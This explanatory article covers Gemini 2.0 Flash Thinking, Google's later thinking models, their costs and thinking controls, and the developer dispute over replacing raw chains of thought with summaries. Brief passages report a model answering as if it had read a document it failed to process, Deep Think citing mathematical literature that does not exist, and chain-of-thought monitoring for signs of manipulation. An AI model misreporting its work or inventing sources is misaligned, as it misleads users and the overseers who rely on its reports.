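# Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Google DeepMind's move to reasoning models

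## What was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and why did Google release it?

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental was a large language model that Google released on 19 December 2024. It was the first model Google trained to write out its reasoning before answering, and at first users could read that reasoning in full. Google calls such models thinking models, while most of the field calls them reasoning models. Flash Thinking was a small, fast and free experiment. It matters mostly because Google had built the same ability into its main Gemini models by the middle of 2025.

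### Tokens, forward passes and chains of thought

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each new token, the model runs all the text so far through its network once. This run, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

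Every forward pass involves roughly the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard, though the amount grows somewhat with the length of the text. A model that answers at once can therefore do very little computation, since a five-token answer gets only five passes. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of working, the same answer has 2,005 passes behind it. The working also stays in the text, so later passes can build on the results of earlier ones. Researchers call the computation a model uses to answer a query inference-time compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

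A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model produces on the way to an answer. The term comes from Google researchers Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* showed that a large model would write such steps if the prompt contained a few worked examples. One test question concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the method raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a standard set of maths word problems. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

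It would be natural to conclude that the extra passes do all the work. Wei and colleagues tested this by having the model print a row of dots before its answer, as many dots as there were characters in the equation it needed. Accuracy stayed about where it had been without any dots. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. So the content of the steps mattered as well as the number of passes, at least in models that nobody had trained to use the extra room. (The rows of dots were short, which leaves open what thousands of them would do.)

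This kind of prompting draws on an ability the model already has, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that ability. The model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts, such as those that reach the right answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make text like the rewarded text more probable. Nobody has to write out the ideal chain of thought, because useful habits earn more reward and so become more common.

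OpenAI, Google's main rival, did this at large scale with o1, which it previewed on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and drop an approach that was failing. Its accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking on each problem. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

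### The December release

Google had published the prompting method in 2022 but had no reasoning model available when o1 came out. Its existing models answered immediately, which the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Google's Gemini Team, 2025) later described as limiting how much inference-time compute they could use. SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model* (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that several Google teams were building reasoning models, and a later report by The Information that more than 200 staff were working on the project.

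*Google's Gemini 2.0 "Flash Thinking" is Google's answer to OpenAI's o1*, an article in The Decoder, describes two further pressures. Google had reportedly gained little from adding more training data to Gemini 2.0, which made it more attractive to seek progress by using more computation when the model answers. It had also made a deal worth up to $2.5 billion with the start-up Character.ai that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The Decoder took Flash Thinking to be the first result of Shazeer's work on reasoning. This is the press's interpretation of Google's motives, and Google's own statements discussed better reasoning without mentioning catching up. But the release came three months after o1 and used the same basic idea, so the press was probably right about the rivalry.

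Google built the new model on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a mid-range model it had released eight days earlier. In its release log entry for 19 December, Google called it a "test-time compute model" whose thought process users can see while it generates a response. In the developer documentation, Google described it as an experimental model "trained to generate the 'thinking process' the model goes through", and said this training made it better at reasoning than Gemini 2.0 Flash. This wording presents the extra text as the process by which the model arrives at its answer, which is a stronger claim than that the text helps.

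The first version accepted at most 32,000 tokens of input, as text or images, and returned at most 8,000 tokens of text. It could not call built-in tools such as web search or code execution. Developers could use it in Google AI Studio, a web workspace for trying out Gemini models, or call it from their own programs through the Gemini API. The API labeled the thoughts and the answer in each response so that a program could tell them apart. 9to5Google reported on the day of release that AI Studio users could expand a panel and watch the reasoning appear before the final answer.

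Three Google staff presented the model on social media. Silicon Republic's *Google unveils new AI model with ‘stronger reasoning capabilities’* (2024) identifies Jeff Dean as chief scientist for Google DeepMind and Google Research, and Logan Kilpatrick as product lead for AI Studio. Dean wrote that Google had trained the model "to use thoughts to strengthen its reasoning" and that results looked promising with more inference-time computation. Kilpatrick, as quoted by Maginative, wrote that the model "plans (with thoughts visible)" and could solve complex problems "with Flash speeds". Shazeer, who had returned to Google and was working on reasoning models, posted a demonstration on a probability problem and said the approach made the model more systematic on complex tasks.

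Early tests by outsiders had mixed results. In *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, written on release day, the independent developer Willison (2024) found that the model produced very long answers, including 2,277 tokens of output for a harder variant of the river-crossing puzzle. Given a diagram of a circle of radius 3 with the right-angled corner of a triangle at its centre, the model correctly calculated the overlap as 9π/4, a quarter of the circle. But when Willison asked for a drawing in code, stray commentary on the thought process corrupted the start of the answer. Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 'reasoning' AI model*, welcomed the visible thoughts as an "audit trail" that might help make models safer, but also reported TechCrunch's finding that the model miscounted the letter R in "strawberry".

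The most quoted early result came from LMArena, where visitors see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. Flash Thinking debuted in first place in every category of the site's Chatbot Arena leaderboard, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had ranked third overall and second in mathematics. But the leaderboard included only OpenAI's earlier releases, not yet the full o1, which The Decoder expected to outperform Flash Thinking. Voters can also prefer a wrong answer to a hard problem.

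### The January version

Google replaced the December model on 21 January 2025. *Updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model now available* (Li, 2025) reported that the new version accepted 1 million tokens of input instead of 32,000, could run code and could write longer outputs. Google also said that the model's thoughts and final answers now contradicted each other less often.

This time, exam scores were available to compare with those of rivals. One rival was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a day earlier, on 20 January, with weights that anyone could download. The figures below come from *Gemini Thinks Faster*, a news article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. They date from early 2025, and later models have far surpassed all of them.

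| Test | Flash Thinking, December 2024 | Flash Thinking, January 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 35.5% | 73.3% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 74.2% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 70.7% | 75.4% | 78.2% | no image input |

The mathematics score jumped within five weeks. An AIME paper has 15 questions, so the January score corresponds to 11 right answers, compared with an average of 11.1 for o1 and about 12 for DeepSeek-R1. On these numbers, Google had nearly caught up with o1 but still trailed it slightly on all three tests.

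The science score is less certain. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of model results, and its *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* lists the model at 57% on GPQA Diamond, 17 points below Google's figure. Epoch's number for o1 matches OpenAI's, and its number for DeepSeek-R1 is within three points of the one in the table. If Epoch's result for Flash Thinking is more accurate than Google's, the January model trailed both rivals in science by a wide margin. Epoch's data also show that the million-token input limit did not by itself make the model good at using long inputs. Flash Thinking scored 53% on Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models handle long texts, compared with 69% for DeepSeek-R1 and 83% for o1.

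As VentureBeat pointed out, OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, which scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. Google's advantage was price, since the new Flash Thinking was free to try, within usage limits, while OpenAI's top subscription cost $200 a month. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, the January version also topped LMArena's leaderboard, which is based on user votes, 17 points above its predecessor. Its one weak spot was how it formatted its answers.

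Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, linked the model to earlier work that started with AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go. He wrote that the company had been "pioneering these types of planning systems for over a decade". The two systems are loosely related in that both used computation when deciding on an output, but AlphaGo searched through possible moves, whereas Flash Thinking wrote text.

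Epoch ranks the January model 4th of the 89 models it tracked at the time of release. By December 2026 the model had fallen to 152nd of 248, and the best GPQA Diamond score was 97%.

### From an experiment to every Gemini model

The model had been a tool for developers until 5 February 2025, when Google released it to the general public in the Gemini app. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google also released an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro that day. The thinking model was free to use, and a second variant could work with YouTube, Search and Google Maps.

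Google explained in its announcement, *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app*, that the model displayed its thought process "so you can see why it responded in a certain way", and so that users could check its assumptions and trace its reasoning. Five months earlier, OpenAI had chosen to hide o1's raw thoughts from users. It wanted to keep the option of monitoring them for signs of manipulation, so it planned not to train them on company policy, and it didn't want users to see thoughts without that training. In May 2025, Google replaced the full thoughts with summaries.

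By then Flash Thinking was no longer central to Google's plans. On 25 March 2025 the company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, a larger model with thinking on by default. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, called Flash Thinking "our first thinking model" and announced that Google was now "building these thinking capabilities directly into all of our models". He said this was meant to help the models handle harder problems and support more capable agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. He attributed the new model's performance to a much stronger base model and improved training afterwards, so its lead on the benchmarks of the day does not measure the effect of thinking alone.

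Google kept to the plan. Its current documentation, *Gemini thinking*, lists twelve models, and eleven of them have thinking turned on by default. The exception is the low-cost Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where it has to be turned on. Flash Thinking itself remained experimental, and in November 2025 Google announced that it would shut down every version on 2 December.

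## How do Gemini models think before they answer, and how much does it help?

Google retired Flash Thinking, but its successors work the same way. A Gemini thinking model first writes its thoughts, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and then its answer. Training makes the model likely to use the extra forward passes productively.

### How Google trains the models

Google uses a problem from the 2025 AIME in its developer documentation as an example of a task that deserves a lot of thinking. The task is to find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. With b above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70. A thinking model can write out these steps before it answers.

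The problem would also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether the final answer is 70. *Gemini 2.5* calls this kind of signal a verifiable reward. Programming tasks can provide one too, since a computer can run the model's code against tests. For tasks with no single right answer, Google used "model-based generative rewards", in which a model judges the response. Google spent more computation on reinforcement learning than it had for Gemini 1.5 and changed the algorithm so that longer training runs stayed stable. It also made the training tasks more varied, adding some that required several successive actions or tool use.

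Google also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller models partly by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. For each position in a text, the teacher produces probabilities for the next token. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so Google kept only a limited number at each position. Some of 2.5 Flash's ability therefore comes from a larger model rather than from its own trial and error.

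Google describes the change from Flash Thinking to Gemini 2.5 mostly by what the newer models can do. Gemini 2.5 can think about video and audio as well as text and images, and it can output about 64,000 tokens, eight times as many as the first Flash Thinking model. It can also search the web partway through its reasoning, think about the results and search again. Google says the new series "incorporates Thinking natively across all domains", so that one model can handle both hard problems and everyday requests.

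The technical report omits most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the training. It does not identify the reinforcement learning algorithm, the number of training problems or the amount of computation. It also does not state whether Google penalised long thoughts, or whether it rewarded the thoughts as well as the answers, which affects how far a reader can trust the thoughts. Outsiders know the components of the training but cannot tell which of them produced the improvement.

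### What thinking costs

Suppose a model writes 8,000 tokens of thoughts and then a 200-token answer. That takes 8,200 forward passes, 41 times as many as the answer alone. The ratio of computation is a little higher, because each later pass uses more preceding text.

The price rises by the same factor of 41, because Google charges for thoughts as output. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists a single rate for "response and reasoning". For Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, two of Google's newest models, the standard rate since 1 December 2026 is $20 per million tokens. At that rate, the 200-token answer would cost $0.004 without thoughts and $0.164 with them, plus a small charge for the question as input. On the cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at $7.50 per million, the answer would cost $0.0015 without thoughts and about $0.06 with them. Developers pay for the full thoughts, though the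 Gemini API returns only a summary.

These sums are small for one question, but a company that sends Argon a million such questions a month would pay $164,000 with the thoughts and $4,000 without them. The user also has to wait for all 8,000 thinking tokens before the answer begins.

### From thinking budgets to thinking levels

By default, most Gemini models adjust the length of their thoughts to the difficulty of the request. With the 2.5 series, Google added a thinking budget, a number of tokens that a developer can set for each request. The permitted range depends on the model, as Google's documentation sets out:

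| Model | Permitted budget, in tokens | If the developer sets no budget | Can a developer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128 to 32,768 | Model adjusts its own length | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 to 24,576 | Model adjusts its own length | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 512 to 24,576, or 0 for none | No thinking | Yes |

Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, caps automatic thinking at 8,192 tokens in models before Gemini 3. The 8,000 tokens in the example above are therefore close to the most such a model would use unless a developer asked for more. Google Cloud describes the budget as an upper limit, but according to the developer documentation, a model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget, so it is safer to treat it as an approximate limit.

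Gemini 3 replaced the numeric budget with a named thinking level: minimal, low, medium or high. Not every model accepts all four. Gemini 3.1 Pro defaults to high, and developers can't turn its thinking off. The Flash models from 3.5 to 3.8 default to medium, and Flash-Lite models default to minimal, which still allows a little thinking on complex tasks. Developers could still send budgets to Gemini 3 models, but Google warned of "unexpected performance" if they did so with Gemini 3 Pro.

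A level spares the developer from guessing how many tokens a problem needs, but it also removes the numerical limit, which can be expensive. In *thinkingLevel*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported 391 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash over two days in June 2026, with the level set to low for at least some of them. The tasks were simple, such as finding a web address or sorting companies into categories. The answers came to 50,748 tokens and the thoughts to 2,694,099, or 53 times as many. In 40 of the calls, the model wrote more than 10,000 tokens of thoughts. One customer's log does not establish how common the problem was, but it does show that a low setting or a simple task does not guarantee a small bill.

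The same kind of control came to the Gemini app in October 2026. Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, reported that all users were getting thinking levels, but those without a paid plan could no longer choose their model. The levels are Low, Medium and High, and they replace an earlier option called Extended Thinking, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

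### How much longer thinking helps

The most direct evidence that thinking helps comes from an experiment in *Gemini 2.5*, in which Google varied only the model's thinking budget. On AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems), larger budgets brought what Google called "significantly higher accuracy". Google's web-research agent, Deep Research, also did better with more computation. In June 2025, it scored 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, and 32.4% with the extra computation.

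Comparing Gemini generations gives a rougher estimate of the gains but shows more clearly where they occur. The version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google tested here answered without thinking.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 Flash, no thinking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.1% | 59.3% | 74.2% |
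| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.2% | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| FACTS Grounding (keeping to a supplied document) | 84.6% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 29.9% | 26.9% | 54.0% |

The 2.5 models also had better data and a stronger base model, so no gain here is due entirely to thinking. Comparing the rows is more informative. From 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, the mathematics and programming scores both more than doubled, but the score on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, fell slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on SimpleQA, probably because a larger model stores more facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did not think, had also beaten 1.5 Flash on that test, by 24.9% to 8.6%.

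This pattern makes sense because each line of the base-b problem follows from the one before, so a model that writes the lines down can reach an answer it could not have produced directly. A model cannot work out an obscure politician's birthplace this way, and if it did not learn the fact in training, 8,000 tokens of thoughts will not supply it, though they may make a guess look better supported. Google's documentation for developers also lists fact retrieval among the tasks that do not need thinking, with "Where was DeepMind founded?" as an example.

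More thinking could even do harm on such questions, because a model that would otherwise have declined to answer might guess confidently after thinking for longer.

Even on tasks that take many steps, longer thinking may stop helping at some point. A tax return involves a lot of arithmetic, but it also depends on knowing the rules and looking up the right figures. If a model gets a rule or figure wrong, thinking for longer is unlikely to correct it. Google's three tests all reward long reasoning, so its results on them are a poor guide to how much a larger thinking budget would help with a task like this.

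### Deep Think

Each step in a longer chain of thought also builds on the steps before it, so a model that takes a wrong turn early may spend the rest of its budget on a hopeless approach. In Deep Think, a mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google announced in May 2025, the model instead develops several hypotheses in parallel and criticises them before it settles on an answer.

If a model makes n independent attempts at a problem, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 30% and eight attempts, that chance is 94%. Running the attempts in parallel uses eight times the computation of a single attempt without taking eight times as long. In practice the benefit is smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes and the model still has to identify the correct one.

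On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 59.6% of the tasks with a single attempt and 67.2% when it could make several and select one. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 48.9% to 60.3%. The runs with several attempts rely on the same principle as Deep Think, trying more than once and choosing well, though they did not use Deep Think itself.

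Deep Think's best-known result came in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, where an advanced version solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. As Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* points out, Google released what it called a "variation" of that model to the public, so the medal does not measure the performance of the version subscribers could use. Epoch tested the public version by hand through the Gemini app because Google offered no API for it. Even with parallel thinking and web search, Deep Think several times cited mathematical literature that did not exist or did not contain the stated result.

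Google tested the 2026 successor, Gemini 3 Deep Think, on a broader range of subjects. Its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* covers physics, quantum mechanics and chemistry as well as mathematics and code. Google compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which ran at their maximum reasoning settings by default. It generally counted one final answer per question. That rule doesn't limit the computation behind each answer, so a system that explores many lines of reasoning before it answers can use far more than its rivals. Li (2026), in *Gemini app limiting what models free & AI Plus users can access*, reported in October that Google was widening access to Deep Think by adding it to the AI Pro subscription.

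### Thinking in Gemini 4

Google opened its next generation of models to the public in the autumn of 2026, announcing the first on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and another on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). These models still think before they answer, and developers still control that thinking with levels.

Gemini products now differ in how much they think. Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained*, a tutorial for programmers, describes Carbon as "Argon with more thinking", with the same tools and price per token. Carbon still costs more to use because it writes more tokens before each answer. *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, reports that Argon generated 110 million tokens across ten tests at the high thinking level, compared with a median of 82 million for similar models. Argon also scored 53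 on the company's index, about twice the median of 26. The average cost was $1.99 per task at the introductory price, which has since doubled.

Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheaper model, became available on 12 November and completed the move away from budgets. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reported that any request that includes a thinking budget now fails with an error. Hydrogen thinks at the high level by default, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash defaulted to medium, so an app that only swaps the model's name may become slower and more expensive. The Gemini API also offers a new level above high, called xhigh.

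The maximum response length has also grown. A Gemini 4 model can generate up to a million tokens in one response, according to Google Cloud's price list, compared with 8,000 for the first Flash Thinking model. Since 13 November, customers may have to pay for responses longer than 32,000 tokens even if the connection times out before the answer arrives.

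## What could users see of the thoughts, and why did developers object to summaries?

Developers pay for every token in a Gemini model's thoughts, but Google now shows them only a summary. It originally showed them the raw thoughts (the full, unedited chain of thought), but withdrew these from the Gemini API and, some months later, from Google AI Studio.

### When the raw thoughts disappeared

| Period | Google AI Studio | Gemini API |
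|---|---|---|
| From 19 December 2024 | Raw thoughts | Raw thoughts by default |
| Later in January 2025 | Raw thoughts | Raw thoughts, if the developer asked for them |
| From about 31 January 2025 | Raw thoughts | No thoughts |
| From 20 May 2025 | Summaries | Summaries, if the developer asks for them |

In its first documentation for Flash Thinking, Google explained that a standard API request returned the thoughts and the answer as two parts, and it supplied code for printing each. It also advised developers to consider how much of the thoughts to show their own users, since they could be long. Willison called the model from his command line on release day and said its chain of thought for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle was interesting to read. VentureBeat was therefore wrong when it reported, in covering the later dispute, that accessing the reasoning through the API "wasn't previously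 possible".

In January, Google changed the default, and developers then had to request the thoughts with a setting called include_thoughts. Then the setting stopped working. A developer reported the problem on Google's forum in *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, where CoT stands for chain of thought. On 31 January, Deshpande (2025) added that none of 100 queries had returned the thoughts. A Google employee first promised to look into it, then announced that the team had "made a decision to only show thoughts in Google AI Studio". When asked whether this was permanent, the employee said they believed so, but gave no reason for the decision.

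Months later, Kilpatrick confirmed this history in *Massive Regression*, the forum thread in which developers protested against the summaries, by referring to the time "when we removed it from the API". Other Google staff may have contributed to the confusion. One wrote in *Has the API changed in gemini-2.0-flash-thinking-exp-01-21* that the team had "initially" decided to show thoughts only in AI Studio, which leaves out the six weeks when the API returned them. In May 2025, staff told a user who asked about the API in *How to retrieve "Thoughts" (reasoning process) along with the response* that only AI Studio gave access to the thoughts.

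Google introduced thought summaries at I/O, its annual developer conference, on 20 May 2025. In another post titled *Gemini 2.5*, it presented them as a new API feature "for more transparency". That description was fair for developers who used the API, because they had seen no thoughts since January. Google did not mention in the post that AI Studio was losing its raw thoughts at the same time. Three days later, Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Gemini API I/O updates* that the raw chain of thought in AI Studio "has also been updated with the new thought summaries". The Gemini app, which had displayed thoughts since February, also switched to summaries.

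### How summaries and signatures work

Although its raw thoughts are now hidden, the model still writes out its full chain of thought and uses all of it to produce the answer. A separate model summarises the thoughts, with headings, the main details and any tool calls. If a developer streams the response, the API sends rolling summaries while the model is still thinking, so the summarising model must process the thoughts in portions.

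One of Google's examples is a puzzle about three people who live in a red, a green and a blue house. Alice doesn't live in the red house, Bob doesn't live in the green one, and Carol lives in neither, so Carol has the blue house, Alice the green and Bob the red. In the sample output, the summary begins with the heading "Evaluating the clues" and the words "I'm considering". The API reports 297 tokens of thoughts and 171 tokens of answer. If the model had misread the clue about Carol, the mistake would probably appear somewhere in the 297 tokens, but a summary of a sentence or two might well omit it.

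Hidden thoughts also make long conversations harder. In its standard form, the Gemini API keeps no memory between requests, so a developer's program has to send the whole conversation each time, and it can't send back thoughts that it never received. This matters most when the model uses tools. For example, a travel assistant might think for 3,000 tokens and then ask the developer's program to look up the price of a train from Lyon to Turin. The program sends the price in a new request. If the earlier thoughts are missing, the model has to continue without the plan that called for the price.

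Google uses thought signatures, which are encrypted representations of a model's thoughts, to let the model continue its reasoning from one request to the next. The developer's program can't read a signature, but it stores it and returns it with the next request. According to Google's documentation, Gemini 2.5 models produce signatures only when a request includes tools they can call. Gemini 3 models may attach one to any part of a response, and the developer must return those that come with tool calls. The first Flash Thinking model had no comparable feature and, by default, did not carry its thoughts from one turn to the next.

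### What developers objected to

A user called Ji_LingXuan opened the thread *Massive Regression* as the change took effect, complaining in the first post that Google had "silently ripped away" a valuable feature. The thread received 105 replies, the last in September 2025. It had 9,443 views when the forum later listed it as related to an earlier post, PriNova's *Any news about the missing “thinking” part in the API @Logan_Kilpatrick*. People who are content with a change rarely join a thread like this, so it is poor evidence of how many developers minded, but better evidence of what they had used the thoughts for.

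Developers had used the raw thoughts mainly to debug prompts, because the thoughts showed at which step a response had gone wrong. One user wrote that reading the thoughts had made them "feel like an engineer again instead of a LLM slot machine addict". Another argued that summaries inherently lose information, and easily lose the small shifts in reasoning that matter most when refining a prompt. A third reported that the thoughts had also "helped enormously" in tuning agentic workflows. A Google staff member conceded much of this, writing that the summaries were not providing "the depth and nuance you need", especially for debugging prompts and checking Gemini's assumptions.

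Users could also catch misread instructions early by reading the thoughts. One user often noticed that the model had "subtly misunderstood my requirements", or that it had failed to process a document but then answered as if it had found it. Sometimes the user had caused the problem, for example by leaving a crucial fact out of the prompt. Another user in the thread had previously got something useful within seconds, but now waited up to five minutes for the answer.

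Other users missed the criticism in the full thoughts, which they said were blunter about flaws in their work than Gemini's usually polite answers. One gave an example of the kind of thought they had found useful: "The user is clearly wrong here, but it's better to remain polite". Summaries removed this bluntness. These users treated the thoughts as the model's candid opinion, an assumption that some researchers dispute.

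Users also complained about the summaries themselves. One found them "often just plain wrong", and another saw the same paragraph two or three times in a row. Nobody in the thread measured how often these problems occurred.

Kilpatrick gave his detailed answer on or after 31 May, since it follows a comment with that date by Yiu (2025) in *Massive Regression*. He defended the change in the Gemini app, saying that the share of people who read thoughts there was "very small" and that summaries made a better product. That is plausible for a general-purpose assistant but has little bearing on developers who use AI Studio. Kilpatrick said the developers' case made "perfect sense" and that bringing raw thoughts back to AI Studio was "something we can explore". He could imagine raw thoughts eventually becoming a "critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more while they reason, because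 people will need to trace what the models did.

Some users also believed that the summaries had made Gemini's answers worse. Kilpatrick replied that the change was "purely cosmetic", because the model still reasoned with its full thoughts and the summary came afterwards. Google had released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro two weeks before the conference, and he acknowledged many reports that it did worse on certain tasks. That release, rather than the summaries, may explain the worse answers that users noticed.

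The bill was another grievance. One user objected that hiding the thoughts "removes all accountability and auditing", because customers could no longer verify the number of tokens they paid for. The API does report the number, as in the house puzzle, but a customer who sees "297" has no text to count. Google's replies in the thread did not address this. (Anyone using Flash Thinking through the API had already been unable to check since January.)

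Google responded most directly to the complaint about the lack of notice. One user wrote that Google had acted "without warning, or so much as an announcement". A product manager for the Gemini API accepted that developers needed more warning and promised "early notice if we are switching anything". The product manager's only comment on the decision itself was that teams sometimes have to "weigh a lot of pros and cons", without naming any.

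Many users had asked for a simple switch between summaries and raw thoughts. After Kilpatrick's answer, one of them asked why Google had now removed raw thoughts from AI Studio if it had earlier kept them there because developers needed them. Google did not explain this in its replies.

### Were the summaries meant to stop rivals copying Gemini?

Users in the thread suspected that Google wanted to keep competitors from distilling Gemini. Google's own distillation, described earlier, trains a small model on a larger model's probabilities for each next token. A rival has no access to those probabilities, but it can train a model on text alone if it has a large set of problems and another model's written reasoning on each.

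In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a small amount of that text could be enough to train another model. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and used the Flash Thinking API to collect the model's thoughts and answer for each. They removed faulty examples and any question that either of two open models could already solve. They chose 1,000 of the rest, favouring long chains of thought and covering 50 subject areas. They used these examples to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors, or about seven processor-hours.

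They also devised budget forcing, a way to make the trained model think for longer. When the model is about to stop thinking, the software blocks the marker that would end its thoughts and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after the added "Wait" and found three.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond |
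|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After training, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

AIME 2024 had 30 problems, of which the trained model solved 17 and Flash Thinking solved 18, or 60%. Google reported 73.3% for the January version of Flash Thinking, so the 60% is only a rough measure of the teacher's ability. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial improvement over training on 1,000. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct, so the model was evidently learning how to work through problems more than it was learning right answers.

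Qwen could already solve 84% of the MATH500 problems before the experiment, so the short training run mainly drew out an ability that someone else had paid to build, rather than copying Gemini. A laboratory starting from a weak model would gain less. Still, a company that had spent heavily on reinforcement learning had reason to worry if seven processor-hours could bring another model so close to its own on competition mathematics.

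Google withdrew the thoughts from the API before it withdrew them from AI Studio, which fits this worry. An API lets a program collect tens of thousands of examples, whereas a person reading AI Studio sees one response at a time. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, had to enter all 30 AIME problems by hand on Flash Thinking's website because an API error made it hard to test the model automatically.

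The timing also hints at a connection with DeepSeek. In Fortune on 29 January 2025, two days before Deshpande's post, Nolan (2025) discussed how OpenAI might gather evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Nolan added that o1's step-by-step answers might help to train a rival even though OpenAI hid the underlying chain of thought. But Google did not connect its decision with DeepSeek, and the timing may be a coincidence.

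Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, also saw a commercial advantage in hiding raw thoughts, telling VentureBeat that competitors could use them for distillation. He suggested, as a "cynical" explanation, that OpenAI had hidden its models' reasoning because people would otherwise notice how incoherent it was.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that attempts to extract the abilities of Google's models had increased and that they came from private companies and researchers around the world. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain Gemini's full reasoning. The range of questions suggested to Google that the people behind it wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google said that its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the "internal reasoning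 traces", but it did not publish figures that would let outsiders check how well. It treats such distillation as theft of intellectual property and a breach of its terms of service.

So by 2026 Google was openly treating Gemini's raw thoughts as something to protect from rivals, and it said in the same report that it typically summarises them before users see them. Google did not say that this was why it had introduced summaries in 2025, but protection against distillation was probably a large part of the reason. It explains why Google removed the thoughts from a developers' tool and offered no option to restore them, which the forum replies don't explain.

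It is harder to judge how much protection Google gained. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek-R1 could still see its reasoning. In the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, a model trained on 800,000 examples from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, well above their own model. Rivals who only wanted a good supply of written reasoning could get it from R1, so hiding Gemini's thoughts could protect only what Gemini did better or differently.

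Compromise is difficult because more detail makes a summary more useful both to developers looking for mistakes and to competitors collecting training data. Users in the thread suggested solutions such as daily limits on raw thoughts or access only for customers who had proved their identity. The product manager instead asked for help in finding "just the right amount of detail" for the summaries.

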